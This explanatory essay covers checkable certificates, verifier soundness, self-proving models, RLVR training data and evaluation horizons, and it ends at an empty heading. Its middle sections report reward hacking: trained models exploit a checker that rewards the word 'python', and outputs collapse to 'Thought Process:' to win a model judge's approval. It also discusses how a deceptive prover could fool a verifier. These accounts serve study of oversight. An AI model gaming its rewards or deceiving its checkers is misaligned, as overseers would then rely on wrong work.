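# How Much Scientific and Economic Work Admits Checkable Certificates

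## What is a checkable certificate?

A checkable certificate is extra information that comes with an answer and lets a checker confirm that the answer is correct, usually with much less effort than it took to find. The idea comes from mathematics and computer science, where a proof or a short list of numbers can show that a result is right, no matter who produced it. It matters for artificial intelligence because AI systems now produce proofs, programs and analyses faster than people can read them. Some of this output comes with a certificate that a small program can check quickly, but for much of it people have to rely on tests, experiments, expert opinion or waiting to see whether it turns out to be right.

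The prover is whatever produces the answer, such as a person, a program or an AI model. The verifier is the procedure that reads an answer and its certificate and accepts or rejects. A verifier has soundness if it accepts no wrong answer, or accepts one only with a small known probability, whatever the prover does. Soundness therefore covers both honest mistakes and deliberate deception. A verifier that rejected everything would be sound but useless, so it also needs completeness, which means that every correct answer has a certificate the verifier accepts. Both properties depend on a specification, the exact statement of what counts as correct. The specification gap is the difference between that statement and what the person who wanted the work needs.

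### A worked example

The greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, meaning the largest whole number that divides both, is 21. Euclid's algorithm finds it by repeated division: dividing 1071 by 462 leaves 147, dividing 462 by 147 leaves 21, and dividing 147 by 21 leaves nothing, so 21 is the answer. Someone who doubted it could repeat the divisions. With a certificate there is no need. The certificate is the pair of numbers −3 and 7, and the verifier makes two checks:

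1. 21 is positive and divides both numbers. It does: 1071 = 21·51 and 462 = 21·22.
2. The pair combines the two numbers into the answer. It does: 1071·(−3) + 462·7 = −3213 + 3234 = 21.

No wrong answer can pass both checks. Suppose a positive number g passes, so that g divides 1071 and 462, and g = 1071·x + 462·y for some whole numbers x and y. Any common divisor d of 1071 and 462 divides both 1071·x and 462·y, so it divides their sum, which is g. A positive number is at least as large as each of its divisors, so g is at least as large as d. Since g is itself a common divisor and is at least as large as every other, it is the greatest common divisor. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) gives this proof for any two numbers. The proof does not depend on how x and y were found.

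Each of three wrong answers fails a different check. The number 7 divides both inputs, but every sum of the form 1071·x + 462·y is a multiple of 21, so no pair (x, y) produces 7. The number 42 is such a sum (take x = −6 and y = 14), but it does not divide 1071. The number −21 divides both inputs and equals 1071·3 + 462·(−7), so the verifier would be unsound if it did not also check that the answer is positive.

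Completeness, the separate fact that a suitable pair always exists, follows from Bézout's identity, and a small extension of Euclid's algorithm finds the pair. McConnell and colleagues stress that a user needs to understand why a certificate proves the answer, but not why certificates exist or how the program found one.

They also describe how a bug led two of them, Mehlhorn and Näher, to care about checkable answers. In 1991 LEDA, the algorithm library the two developed, gained a routine for deciding whether a network is planar, meaning that it can be drawn without crossing lines. The published algorithm was correct, but the routine had a bug. In 1993 a researcher sent them a network that the routine had declared non-planar, along with a drawing of it that had no crossings. They took some days to find the bug. They then had the routine justify each answer by giving a layout if the network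 is planar, or a forbidden sub-network that makes such a layout impossible if it is not. A user can now check each answer without having to trust the program in general.

### Interactive proofs and self-proving models

Some true statements have no known short certificate. To show that two networks have the same structure, a prover can exhibit a matching between their points, but nobody knows a general short proof that no matching exists. In an interactive proof, the verifier can instead ask questions based on random choices that the prover cannot see. The verifier secretly picks one of the two networks, shuffles its labels and asks which one it started from. If the networks differ in structure, a powerful enough prover always answers correctly. If they have the same structure, the shuffled copy gives no clue to which network was picked, so the prover can only guess. A false claim that the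 networks differ therefore survives one round with probability one half and twenty rounds with probability below one in a million. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (Shu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses this example and treats an ordinary certificate as an interactive proof with a single message. By a theorem that Adi Shamir published in 1992, every yes-or-no problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable (polynomial) amount of memory has an interactive proof, though the theorem allows the prover unlimited computing power.

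Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, apply this to machine learning. A self-proving model gives an answer and then proves that it is correct to a fixed verifier, which people have designed and analysed in advance. The verifier is sound on every input, meaning that no model, however capable, can get a wrong answer accepted with more than a small known probability. The model's success at proving its answers is measured on average over inputs. If the verifier accepts the model's answer on a fraction β of inputs drawn from some distribution, and accepts a wrong answer with probability at most s, then the model is correct on at least a fraction β − s of inputs. Paradise (2026), in *Self-Proving Models*, a lecture at MIT, contrasts this with the usual basis for trusting a model, its accuracy on test questions. An accuracy of 99% does not assure a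 user that the particular answer they received is correct.

Amit and colleagues tested this idea on greatest common divisors, using the same certificate as above. They trained small language models on pairs of numbers up to 10,000. A model trained only to answer was right 99.8% of the time but proved none of its answers. A model trained on examples of accepted proofs was right 98.8% of the time but proved its answer only 60.3% of the time. Further training that rewarded accepted proofs, an early relative of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), raised this to 78.3%, and a model that had instead seen the intermediate steps of Euclid's algorithm reached 96.0%. The 60.3% model therefore gave a correct answer without a valid proof for more than a third of inputs. Proof-based oversight means relying on an AI system's output only when a sound verifier has accepted a certificate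 for it. Anyone practising it would have had to discard those correct answers, but would not have let in any extra errors.

Much larger models have the same difficulty on harder problems. Shu and colleagues wrote 100 tasks that each require finding a proof and convincing a verifier, and tested ten recent models on them. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, passed 62 on average over three runs. Among the 40 tasks that needed several rounds of questions, the researchers found 8 in which it identified the right method but failed to complete the proof.

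### What the specification leaves out

The greatest common divisor is unusual in having almost no specification gap, because the person asking wants exactly what the definition states. In a discussion of the alignment researcher John Wentworth's essay *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, one example is a shopper who receives from an AI system a mathematical proof that a certain fridge is the best one for her, by her own long-term values. She can check every step and still learn little, because she does not understand her values well enough to tell whether the premises describe them. A more ordinary example from the same discussion is a contractor who delivers a large piece of code. Formal tools could in principle confirm that the code does what the client wants, but stating what the client wants in a formal language may take as much work as writing the code.

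*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) makes the more general point that applying a specification means judging something that already exists, whereas writing one means producing it from scratch. Research on how easy checking is nearly always compares solving a problem with checking a solution against a given standard, so it ignores the effort of writing the standard.

Interactive proofs also run into difficulty when correctness depends on human judgement. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) point out in *How to Avoid Debate* that classical results assume a mathematically defined computation. The correctness of a long legal contract, however, depends on human judgement about each passage. One can model the human as an oracle, which the verifier may consult but cannot look inside. No efficient method then works for every computation, because if the result depends on every judgement being right, the verifier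 has to check them all. Chen and colleagues construct protocols for cases where a small fraction of wrong judgements doesn't change the result, so spot checks suffice. They suggest that asking several people and taking the majority could make many tasks meet this condition. That seems plausible for grading a thousand similar items, but much less so for a contract that one bad clause can ruin.

### Kinds of check, from strongest to weakest

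Most work gets a weaker check than a certificate. The checks below are ordered by how much passing them rules out, but the order is rough because a careful measurement can rule out more than a superficial test suite.

| Kind of check | Is it cheap? | Is it sound? | Whom or what must the user trust? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Cheap to check, often costly to write | Yes, relative to the specification | The checking program, the hardware, the author of the specification |
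| Match with a known answer | Very cheap | For the final answer only, and only if the key is right | Whoever made the answer key |
| Test suite | Usually cheap to run | No | The authors of the tests |
| Simulation or measurement | Anywhere from seconds to years | No, though users can often estimate the error | The model's builders, the instrument, the experimenters |
| Delayed outcome | Cheap to read, slow to arrive | Rarely | Whoever fixed the question in advance and recorded the result |
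| Rubric grading | Cheap with a model, dearer with a person | No | The author of the rubric and the grader |
| Contested judgement | Usually expensive | No agreed standard exists | The judges |

In a formal proof, every step follows fixed rules, so a small program (part of a proof assistant) can check it line by line. The divisor certificate belongs in this row too, because a short theorem guarantees that whatever passes is right. Matching a known answer is the easiest kind of check, and it works well for examinations and for training models. It can't be used on new work, where nobody has the answer yet, and it also passes lucky guesses and bad arguments that end with the right answer.

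A test suite is a finite set of inputs with expected behaviour, and a tester runs the program on each. Testing catches many errors but cannot show that none remain. McConnell and colleagues cite a version of the Pentium processor that went on sale with faulty division hardware because a lookup table was incomplete. Simulation tests a design or hypothesis against a model of the world, and measurement tests it against the world itself. The results are noisy, and the simulated or laboratory conditions may not resemble the ones that matter.

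A delayed outcome is a later event used to judge whether a forecast, an investment or a policy was right. The outcome is hard to dispute, but it may not settle the question. For example, a dry day does not prove that a forecaster who gave rain a 70% chance was wrong. It can also be hard to tell who was to blame for a bad outcome. In an example from the discussion of Wentworth's essay, a hundred workers each build one part of an expensive product, and the product fails at launch. The worker who built one small connector still does not know whether the connector was at fault.

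In rubric grading, a person or a model scores an output against written criteria. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) describes the check in such domains as an approximate judgement of quality, so selecting outputs with it raises their expected quality but does not guarantee the quality of any one output. A prover can also tailor its output to the criteria. Where judgement is contested, even the criteria are in dispute, because competent people disagree about whether the same strategy, essay or policy is good. When a person does the checking, their mistakes are another source of error. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) drops the usual assumption of an ideal checker and bounds the checker's failures separately in the error calculation.

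### Is checking easier than producing?

Checking an answer is often easier than producing one, because producing it means searching through many candidates while checking means examining only one. According to *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024), recovering two 1000-digit primes from their product is practically impossible, yet confirming a proposed pair takes a split second. Any verifier can be used to generate answers slowly, by testing candidates until one passes, so the extra work of generating an answer is the search. The P versus NP question is whether some clever method can always avoid that search, and most computer scientists believe the answer is no.

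The belief that P ≠ NP means that some problems whose solutions are quick to check are much harder to solve than to check. People often take it to mean that checking is easier than solving in general, but it covers only NP, which by definition contains problems whose solutions are quick to check. Outside NP, checking can be harder than producing. Anyone can write a program that halts, for instance one that prints a word and stops, but no procedure can decide for every program whether it halts. Checking is harder here because the checker must handle any program submitted, while the producer can choose one she understands.

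The client can avoid judging every possible program by sending back any whose halting is not obvious, or by demanding a proof along with the program, which puts the burden back on the producer. This works less well if the producer is trying to deceive her, because he will then send programs whose halting looks obvious but isn't. In computer security, it is very hard to confirm that a large program has no security holes, but easy to confirm a correct report of one by running the attack. People who are optimistic about delegating work to AI rely on the ease of checking reports, and expect other AI systems to supply them. Pessimists point out that fixing one reported hole after another never gives assurance that none are left. Which fact matters more depends on whether a job needs only a fair chance of catching faults or must have none.

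Wentworth traces most of his disagreement with Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, to this point. He says Christiano thinks checking solutions is generally easy and so expects that people can delegate even safety research to AI. Wentworth disagrees because he believes most of the goods in his own house are worse than they need to be, in ways he would have paid to fix had he known what to look for. One commenter reported the opposite experience, mostly discovering merits on closer study, though neither of them has counted.

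Experiments with language models as checkers also give mixed results. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 models on nine sets of problems and measured how much a model's accuracy would rise if it kept only answers that a checking model approved. Mathematical and logical tasks gained most, and models gained little on any task from checking their own answers. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models marked the steps of their own solutions to very hard mathematics problems, and the share of steps they marked correctly was consistently higher than the share they had got right. Approving every step would have made these two shares equal, so the result shows only that the models rejected more wrong steps than right ones. For plain facts, checking mostly takes the same knowledge as answering, and *The Future of Facts* (2026) reports an advantage for checking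 only within a certain range of exposure to the data. All of these checkers are models that can approve wrong answers, so none is sound.

When a task has both a clear specification and a sound verifier, little is left to dispute, but people disagree about how much work meets both conditions.

### Four meanings of "how much"

"How much" can refer to the number of tasks, the hours they take, the wages they earn or the value they create, and the four can differ widely. Suppose an engineering office has ten recurring tasks, and six of them, including load calculations, have a sound automatic check. Then 60% of the tasks are checkable. If those six take 10 hours of a 40-hour week, they make up 25% of the hours. If junior staff do them for $30 an hour and senior staff do the rest for $90, they make up 10% of the wages. The share of tasks is also the easiest to manipulate. Listing the load calculations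 as five separate tasks raises it to 10 out of 14, or 71%, without changing the work.

Value is the hardest of the four to divide. The bridge would lose nearly all its value without the load calculations, because nobody could build it safely, or without a sensible decision about where to put it, because nobody would cross it. If each part's share is the value lost without it, the shares add up to far more than 100%. A claim that most value lies in checkable work, or in uncheckable work, therefore has no definite meaning without a stated comparison, such as what the client would lose without that work or what one more hour of it would add.

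## Why has reinforcement learning concentrated on mathematics and code?

AI developers have a practical reason to sort work by how easily a program can check it, because one of their main training methods, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), rewards a model for outputs that an automatic check accepts. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI labs and their suppliers for the research group Epoch AI, trace the current wave of RLVR to o1, a model that OpenAI trained on mathematics and coding problems with verifiable answers. One interviewee said code and mathematics were still the most plentiful kinds of training task.

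### One training step

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, divide a step into four stages. With 16 answers to one problem, a common number, it goes like this:

1. Sampling: the model writes 16 separate answers to the same problem.
2. Scoring: the check gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0. Suppose it accepts 4.
3. Comparison: the training program subtracts the group's average reward, here 0.25, from each reward. Each accepted answer gets an "advantage" of +0.75 and each rejected one −0.25. (Some versions also divide by the spread of the rewards.)
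4. Update: the program adjusts the model's parameters so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and the others less likely.

The model never sees a correct solution, and the check does not identify which part of an accepted answer was any good.

If the check accepts all 16 answers or rejects all 16, every score equals the average, so every advantage is 0 (1 − 1 or 0 − 0) and the model learns nothing from the problem. The training programs for two openly released models, described in *Olmo 3* (2025) and *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), discard such groups. Hard problems produce many of these groups. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time has a probability of 0.98¹⁶, or about 72%, of failing all 16 attempts, and about 27% of failing all 64 if given 64 attempts. Several people told Barber and Denain that they want a pass rate of at least 2–3%, or one success in 64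 or 128 attempts.

Training therefore needs tasks that the model sometimes solves, as well as a good check. *PRISM* (2026), a study of language-model training, pooled 142,000 coding prompts and 100,000 science prompts from public datasets and had a fairly small model attempt each one 16 times. The model produced at least one accepted answer on only about 7,000 of the coding prompts and 17,000 of the science prompts. Recovering two 1000-digit primes from their product has a perfect certificate, but it would be a hopeless training task because the model would have almost no chance of succeeding. In Rad and colleagues' mathematical model, which treats each prompt separately, a success probability of exactly zero stays at zero however long training lasts. In real training, however, practice on easier tasks can bring a harder one within reach.

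### Verifier's law

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei proposes that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He lists five conditions for verifiability, which fit a competition problem well, a bug fix fairly well, and a claim about diet badly.

| Wei's condition | Competition problem with an answer key | Bug fix with tests | Claim that a new diet improves health |
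|---|---|---|---|
| Objective truth: everyone agrees what a good solution is | Yes | Mostly, though engineers may prefer one passing fix to another | Only once someone has defined "improves health" |
| Speed: a check takes seconds | Yes | Seconds to minutes | Years |
| Scalability: many checks can run at once | Yes | Yes, on copies of the program | Each diet needs its own participants |
| Low noise: the verdict tracks quality | Yes for the final answer, less so for the reasoning | Tests miss some errors | Health varies for many other reasons |
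| Graded reward: solutions can be ranked | No, only right or wrong | Yes, by the share of tests passed | Yes, by the size of the effect |

The competition problem fails the last condition, but this matters little because, as Wei notes, averaging over many attempts or problems turns ones and zeros into a graded score. The problem meets the other conditions only because somebody has already written the answer key. Wei calls this front-loading, meaning that work done once in advance makes every later check easy. How verifiable a task is therefore depends partly on how much someone has prepared.

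In *Verifiability*, Andrej Karpathy similarly argues that a model can practise a task if the environment is resettable (a new attempt can start), efficient (many attempts are possible) and rewardable (an automatic process scores each attempt). The diet meets none of these conditions well. Resettability is the useful addition to Wei's list, because the comparison in stage 3 needs many attempts from the same starting point. A sales negotiation has a clear result (the customer signs or doesn't), but nobody can hold the same negotiation with the same customer 16 times.

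Verifier's law follows fairly directly from the mechanism if it is read as a description of what is easy to train on. The historical evidence for it is weaker. Wei observes that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has so far solved most of them. But he also observes that a benchmark that didn't meet the first four conditions would struggle to become popular, so tasks that are hard to check had little chance of being included in the comparison. He makes the stronger claim that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify. It's hard to see what would refute this, since a defender can always say that an unsolved task is impossible or will be solved later.

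### What the training mixes contain

Early public datasets lean heavily towards mathematics. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) introduced GURU, a dataset of 92,000 examples in six domains, to broaden the field. Even so, *Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) counts 54,400 of them as mathematics and 3,700 as simulation, where the model predicts what a program will do without running it. The table below adds the data pool used for PRISM, the data mixes for two models, and one specialised stage from NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026).

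| Source | Prompts | Mathematics | Code | Other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *PRISM*, before filtering | 536,000 | 55% | 26% | Science 19% |
| *Olmo 3*, reasoning version | 104,869 | 29% | 22% | Instruction following 29%, chat 20% |
| *Mellum2 Technical Report*, reasoning version | 259,000 | 28% | 22% | Instruction following 21%, puzzles and other reasoning 13%, tool use 12%, knowledge 4% |
| *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, reasoning stage | 25,600 | 5% | 5% | Science 90% |

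Instruction following here mostly means obeying constraints that a program can test, such as a required format. Mathematics and code together make up about half of the prompts in the Olmo and Mellum mixes, a milder concentration than the usual description of RLVR suggests. The NVIDIA row covers a single stage, which came after training on a much broader mix, so it does not show that mathematics is being phased out. Prompt counts also don't measure how much computing each prompt uses. In another stage of the same NVIDIA project, a single attempt at a programming or search task could run for two hours.

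The range of domains has grown quickly. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes training a model on 21 environments, including terminal use and jailbreak resistance. Two months later, *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) added office and productivity workflows. *Davinci-Tool* (2026) describes 191 simulated domains for tool-using agents, and healthcare has the largest share of places in its combined environments, at 16%.

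Mathematics and code came first largely because tasks were easy to supply. A mathematics task is a question and an answer, and usually needs no environment. For code, programmers had already left large public records of faults and fixes. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes 90,000 tasks for coding agents, built from real GitHub issues, with tests determining the reward. Coding is also a huge market. Training results influenced the choice of tasks too. The Olmo developers gave mathematics and instruction following slightly more weight because training on them seemed to help most.

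### Building checks for office and screen work

A task that involves operating a computer needs an instruction, a starting state for the machine and a script that scores the result, and all three must agree. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *CUA-Gym* that an expert needs hours to write one such set by hand. Live websites are unsuitable because they require logins, limit traffic and cannot be reset to an earlier state. Wang and colleagues had AI agents build 94 imitation web applications that a program can inspect and reset, and added 16 desktop applications.

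Their system then splits the work of making a task between two agents, because a single agent tends to write a scoring script that retraces its own steps instead of testing whether the task is complete. The first agent prepares the starting state and a finished state. The second sees the instruction and both states, but not how the first agent produced them, and writes the scoring script. They repeat this until the script rejects the starting state, so that a model can't earn the reward by doing nothing, and accepts the finished state, so that a model that does the job properly is rewarded.

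After further filtering, the method produced 32,112 tasks. Following a warm-up on recorded successes, training on about a third of these tasks raised the larger of two models' scores on OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of desktop tasks, from 62.2% to 72.6%.

The condition is only a minimum, since it tests the script on two states out of an enormous number. Suppose the task is to add a row of totals to a spreadsheet, and the script checks for the word "Total" in the last row. It correctly rejects the original file and accepts the finished one, but it also accepts a file with the word "Total" and the wrong sums. *UI-Mate* (2026), a report by a team at Tencent, treats the condition as a test of internal consistency and adds two probes. The script should reject a finished state that has been changed into a plausible but wrong one, and accept a correct state reached by a different legitimate route.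 These probes catch many bad scripts, but they still test only a few states and don't prove that the script is correct on the rest.

Much of this can be bought. Barber and Denain's interviewees put the usual price of a task at $200 to $2,000. A replica of a simple website costs around $20,000, and one interviewee mentioned a price of about $300,000 for a good replica of a complex product such as Slack.

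Professional work is also easier to check when the task writer fixes the answer in advance. In *Ignorance or Incompetence?*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) write tasks that depend on an invented in-house convention, such as an unusual threshold, and give the agent a short document that states it. Because the task writer chose the convention, a program can compute the exact answer. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 passed 68% of attempts with the document and none without it. Tian and colleagues did not train a model on the tasks, so the tasks' value as training data is unknown.

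Many of the newer rewards are scores from a language model. Mehta and Chen (2026), in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super*, trained one model separately on five datasets written by experts. Hidden tests scored the software tasks, while a language model scored the other four: writing under constraints, working inside a simulated company, reading charts, and answering questions about documents. The language model's scores can be wrong, but training on them in the simulated company improved results under a stricter check. The pass rate on AutomationBench, a separate set of office tasks scored by a program, rose from 14.8% to 27.5%.

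The word "verifiable" has come to be used more loosely. The Mellum report justifies using RLVR by saying that a program can unambiguously check the response to every prompt, yet its list of checking services includes a language model that grades free-form answers. In the Olmo mix, a model scores responses to some chat prompts without any reference answer.

### A reward is not a certificate

Training needs only a reward that tends to be higher for better answers. This is a far weaker requirement than that of oversight, which needs a check that a capable adversary cannot pass with a wrong answer.

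Suppose that 20% of a model's answers are right, and that a checker accepts 70% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it accepts 14 right ones and 32 wrong ones. The average reward is 0.46, so a right answer has an average advantage of 0.70 − 0.46 = +0.24 and a wrong one has 0.40 − 0.46 = −0.06. Training on these rewards pushes the model towards right answers. But a manager who used every answer the checker accepted would be using wrong answers about 70% of the time.

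Rad and colleagues express the training requirement as J > 0, where J is the share of right answers the checker accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. Here J = 0.70 − 0.40 = 0.30. In their mathematical model, any positive J eventually leads to correct answers, and a smaller J only slows learning. At J = 0 the trained model drifts in no consistent direction, and below zero it gets worse. In their Python programming experiments, training also switched from improving the model to worsening it at J = 0.

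Other evidence suggests that training tolerates a lot of random error, though less than the theory predicts. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, describes an experiment that reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions. The model still reached 72% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 76% with clean rewards. A different model collapsed with only 30% of rewards reversed, although the theory predicts slow learning at worst at that error rate (J = 0.40).

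Soundness requires a checker to reject every possible wrong answer, whereas J is an average over the wrong answers that a model happens to write. A checker that accepts one strange wrong answer in a million may have a J close to 1, but it is useless as a safeguard if a prover can find that answer.

Reinforcement learning can act as such a prover, without any intention to deceive, because it reinforces any output the checker accepts. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a checker for arithmetic problems also rewarded wrong answers if they contained the word "python". Accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a clean checker. In another study, a language-model judge tended to approve answers that opened like reasoning, and after training, 94% of the outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:".

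*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) reports that ordinary test suites that let some wrong programs through did not make wrong programs more common during training. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the harm depends less on how often a checker errs than on whether the model can find an error and trigger it repeatedly. This is fairly good news for training but not for oversight, since a more capable model is likely to find more of the errors.

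A training check can also rely on an answer prepared in advance, which new work does not have. For a financial-research environment, the NVIDIA team had a model write analysts' questions about company filings, then used votes among repeated answers to help decide which questions and answers to keep. Answers chosen this way can provide a useful reward, but agreement among models does not prove them correct.

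Many domains, such as Mehta and Chen's simulated company, are therefore open to RLVR but have no certificate. Their training made a real improvement, but the model still broke at least one rule in 32.5% of AutomationBench tasks, down from 37.3%.

### What the concentration says about sound checks

Most of the mathematics and code in the training mixes has no certificate, so the mixes don't show where sound checks exist. Olmo's mathematics checker compares the final answer with a key and ignores the argument behind it, and its code checker runs a finite set of tests. The formal-proof environment that NVIDIA added for Nemotron 3 Super is an exception. Developers were mainly looking for checks that ran automatically, used few resources and were right often enough to learn from.

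A domain's absence from the training mixes is even weaker evidence about whether its work can be checked. Deciding whether a network is planar has an excellent certificate, but none of these model reports lists it as a separate category, presumably because few customers ask for it. Office work was mostly missing at first and was added within a couple of years, although expense reports had become no easier to check. By then, companies had started to pay for replicas of office software, and models had become good enough to pass some of the tasks.

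The concentration is still weak evidence that mathematics and code are good places to look for certificates. An answer key works because a mathematical question usually has an exact meaning, and a test works because a program does the same thing each time under the same conditions. Formal proof relies on the same exactness, which much ordinary conversation lacks. About a third of the general chat prompts in the Olmo mix come from a collection of users' exchanges with chatbots that includes ambiguous requests and political debates.

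## Does skill gained on checkable tasks carry over to other work?

RLVR makes models better at tasks that a program can score, but its effect on other tasks is less clear. If the skill carries over, AI systems will do a great deal of work that nobody can certify. If it doesn't, they will do well mainly in or near domains with automatic checks, and people will keep doing most other work.

### One curve or two?

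Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, claims in its June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* that every capability it can measure "has so far followed the same curve", including "squishier" ones such as code quality and success on open-ended tasks. Anthropic suggests that research taste, meaning judgement about which problems matter and which results to trust, may be another ability that AI lacks for a time and then acquires, as happened with explaining jokes.

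The philosopher Toby Ord instead expects a separate, lower curve for tasks that resist checking. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. They say most attempts to measure whether AI can automate AI research use verifiable tasks, where progress has been rapid.

These views conflict less than they seem to. Suppose AI can do 16-hour tasks where a check exists and 1-hour tasks where none does, and both lengths double every four months. Both follow the same curve in the sense that they grow at the same rate, but the curve for uncheckable tasks is lower, always four doublings (16 months) behind. The difference in hours also grows, from 15 now to 30 in four months. The important disagreement is over whether the lower curve rises more slowly. If it does, the delay lengthens,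 and AI could stay poor at uncheckable work long after it has mastered the checkable kind.

Anthropic's evidence on abilities that are harder to measure comes from its own staff's use of Claude. By May 2026 Claude succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended coding tasks, up from about 26% half a year earlier, as judged by another copy of Claude. In one example, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude traced the fault to a single obscure setting in about two hours. The engineer had little idea where to look, but the fix was easy to check because the crashes stopped. A task can be open-ended because it has no obvious method or because it has no obvious test of success, and success on the first kind doesn't show that skill carries over to the second.

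A second measurement comes closer to testing judgement. Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude took a detour, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. A copy of Claude that could see how the session ended then compared each model's suggestion with the researcher's choice. Anthropic's best model won 51% of these comparisons in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly, the figures don't show that Claude has better judgement than its users. The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative, though it rests on a model's opinion of what would have worked. Anthropic says large gaps remain in choosing goals.

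### METR's time horizons and judgement tasks

The best-known chart of AI progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR records how long skilled people take to do a set of tasks, mostly in software and research. It then has models attempt the same tasks and fits a curve in which each doubling of task length multiplies a model's odds of success (successes divided by failures) by a fixed factor. The model's time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success. Models usually finish much faster than people, so the horizon is not how long a model can work alone. Anthropic estimates that these horizons have recently doubled about every four months, down from every seven.

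*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, the update added two kinds of task: ones that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and more open-ended ones that depend on judgement. Some capabilities continued to improve exponentially, but models remained weaker at judgement than at coding.

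In one of the judgement tasks, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs. A year earlier the models' work had been "clearly below the bar", but newer models such as Opus 5.5 now reach "borderline above the bar". Newsroom America also reports that METR's staff did not consider any of the AI-designed evaluations useful, which is hard to reconcile with that rating unless a design can be above the bar without being useful. In another judgement task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

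The change in evaluation design is real progress within a year on work that no program can score, but it has no doubling time. A horizon that doubles every four months grows eightfold in a year, and nobody can say whether moving from "clearly below" to "borderline above" is a bigger or smaller improvement. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

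### The tasks OpenAI's employees assign

Two days before METR's update, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) added evidence from the company's own research. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI's models did worse on tasks from employees than on the easier, more verifiable tasks in METR's original suite. The first two rows of the table below give OpenAI's estimates of how often agents finished such tasks without human intervention, as reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The last two rows are rough calculations from those estimates.

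| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks that would take a person 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks that would take a person 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied length at 50% success | About 50 minutes | About 2 hours 10 minutes |
| Implied length at 80% success | About 13 minutes | About 16 minutes |

The calculation assigns the two groups task lengths of about 2.8 and 5.7 hours and fits a METR-style curve through them. In October the odds of success were 0.46/0.54 = 0.85 on the shorter tasks and 0.35/0.65 = 0.54 on the longer ones, so doubling the length multiplied the odds by about 0.63. On this curve, a 50% success rate (odds of 1) corresponds to a task about a third of a doubling shorter than 2.8 hours, or 2 hours 10 minutes. An 80% success rate (odds of 4) corresponds to a task about 3.4 doublings shorter than 2.8 hours, or 16 minutes.

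By this estimate, the length at 50% success doubled about every five months, not much slower than METR's curve, while the length at 80% success hardly changed. A curve through two points can't be tested, and the 80% figures extrapolate from tasks lasting hours to tasks lasting minutes. But the 80% figures do agree with an independent comparison in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), whose figures imply an 80% horizon of about 12 minutes for work inside OpenAI and 9 minutes for work inside Google. Naam calculates that estimates based on METR's suite are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon for the matching model, and 41 times as long as Google's. He also finds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's curve would predict.

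Naam blames the way people build benchmarks. A program must be able to mark each attempt as a success or failure, so test-makers choose clear-cut tasks and leave out the messiness of real work. This is plausible, but his ratios have weaknesses. He did not run the models on METR's tasks; he estimated their METR horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Some of the employees' tasks may also have been impossible for an agent, for example because it lacked access to a system. If a quarter of the tasks at every length were impossible, no model could reach 80% success at any length. In a METR note on the method's limits, one of the original paper's main authors makes the same point about 99% reliability. If faulty tasks hold every model to 98% success, every model's 99% horizon comes out as zero.

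Even so, some of these failures are real rather than measurement error. When an agent can't finish because the request was unclear, the failure comes from the specification gap, which METR's tasks mostly avoid because they are well defined.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of checkability. OpenAI's agents succeeded at an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. Such code is relatively easy to test, since a program can measure its speed and compare its outputs. The METR note describes an even larger gap between two checkable domains. Horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software and research, partly because the models saw the screen poorly. Employees' tasks differ from METR's in several ways, including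 how much background knowledge they require, so poor results on employees' tasks are only indirect evidence about work without a check.

### Research with and without a score

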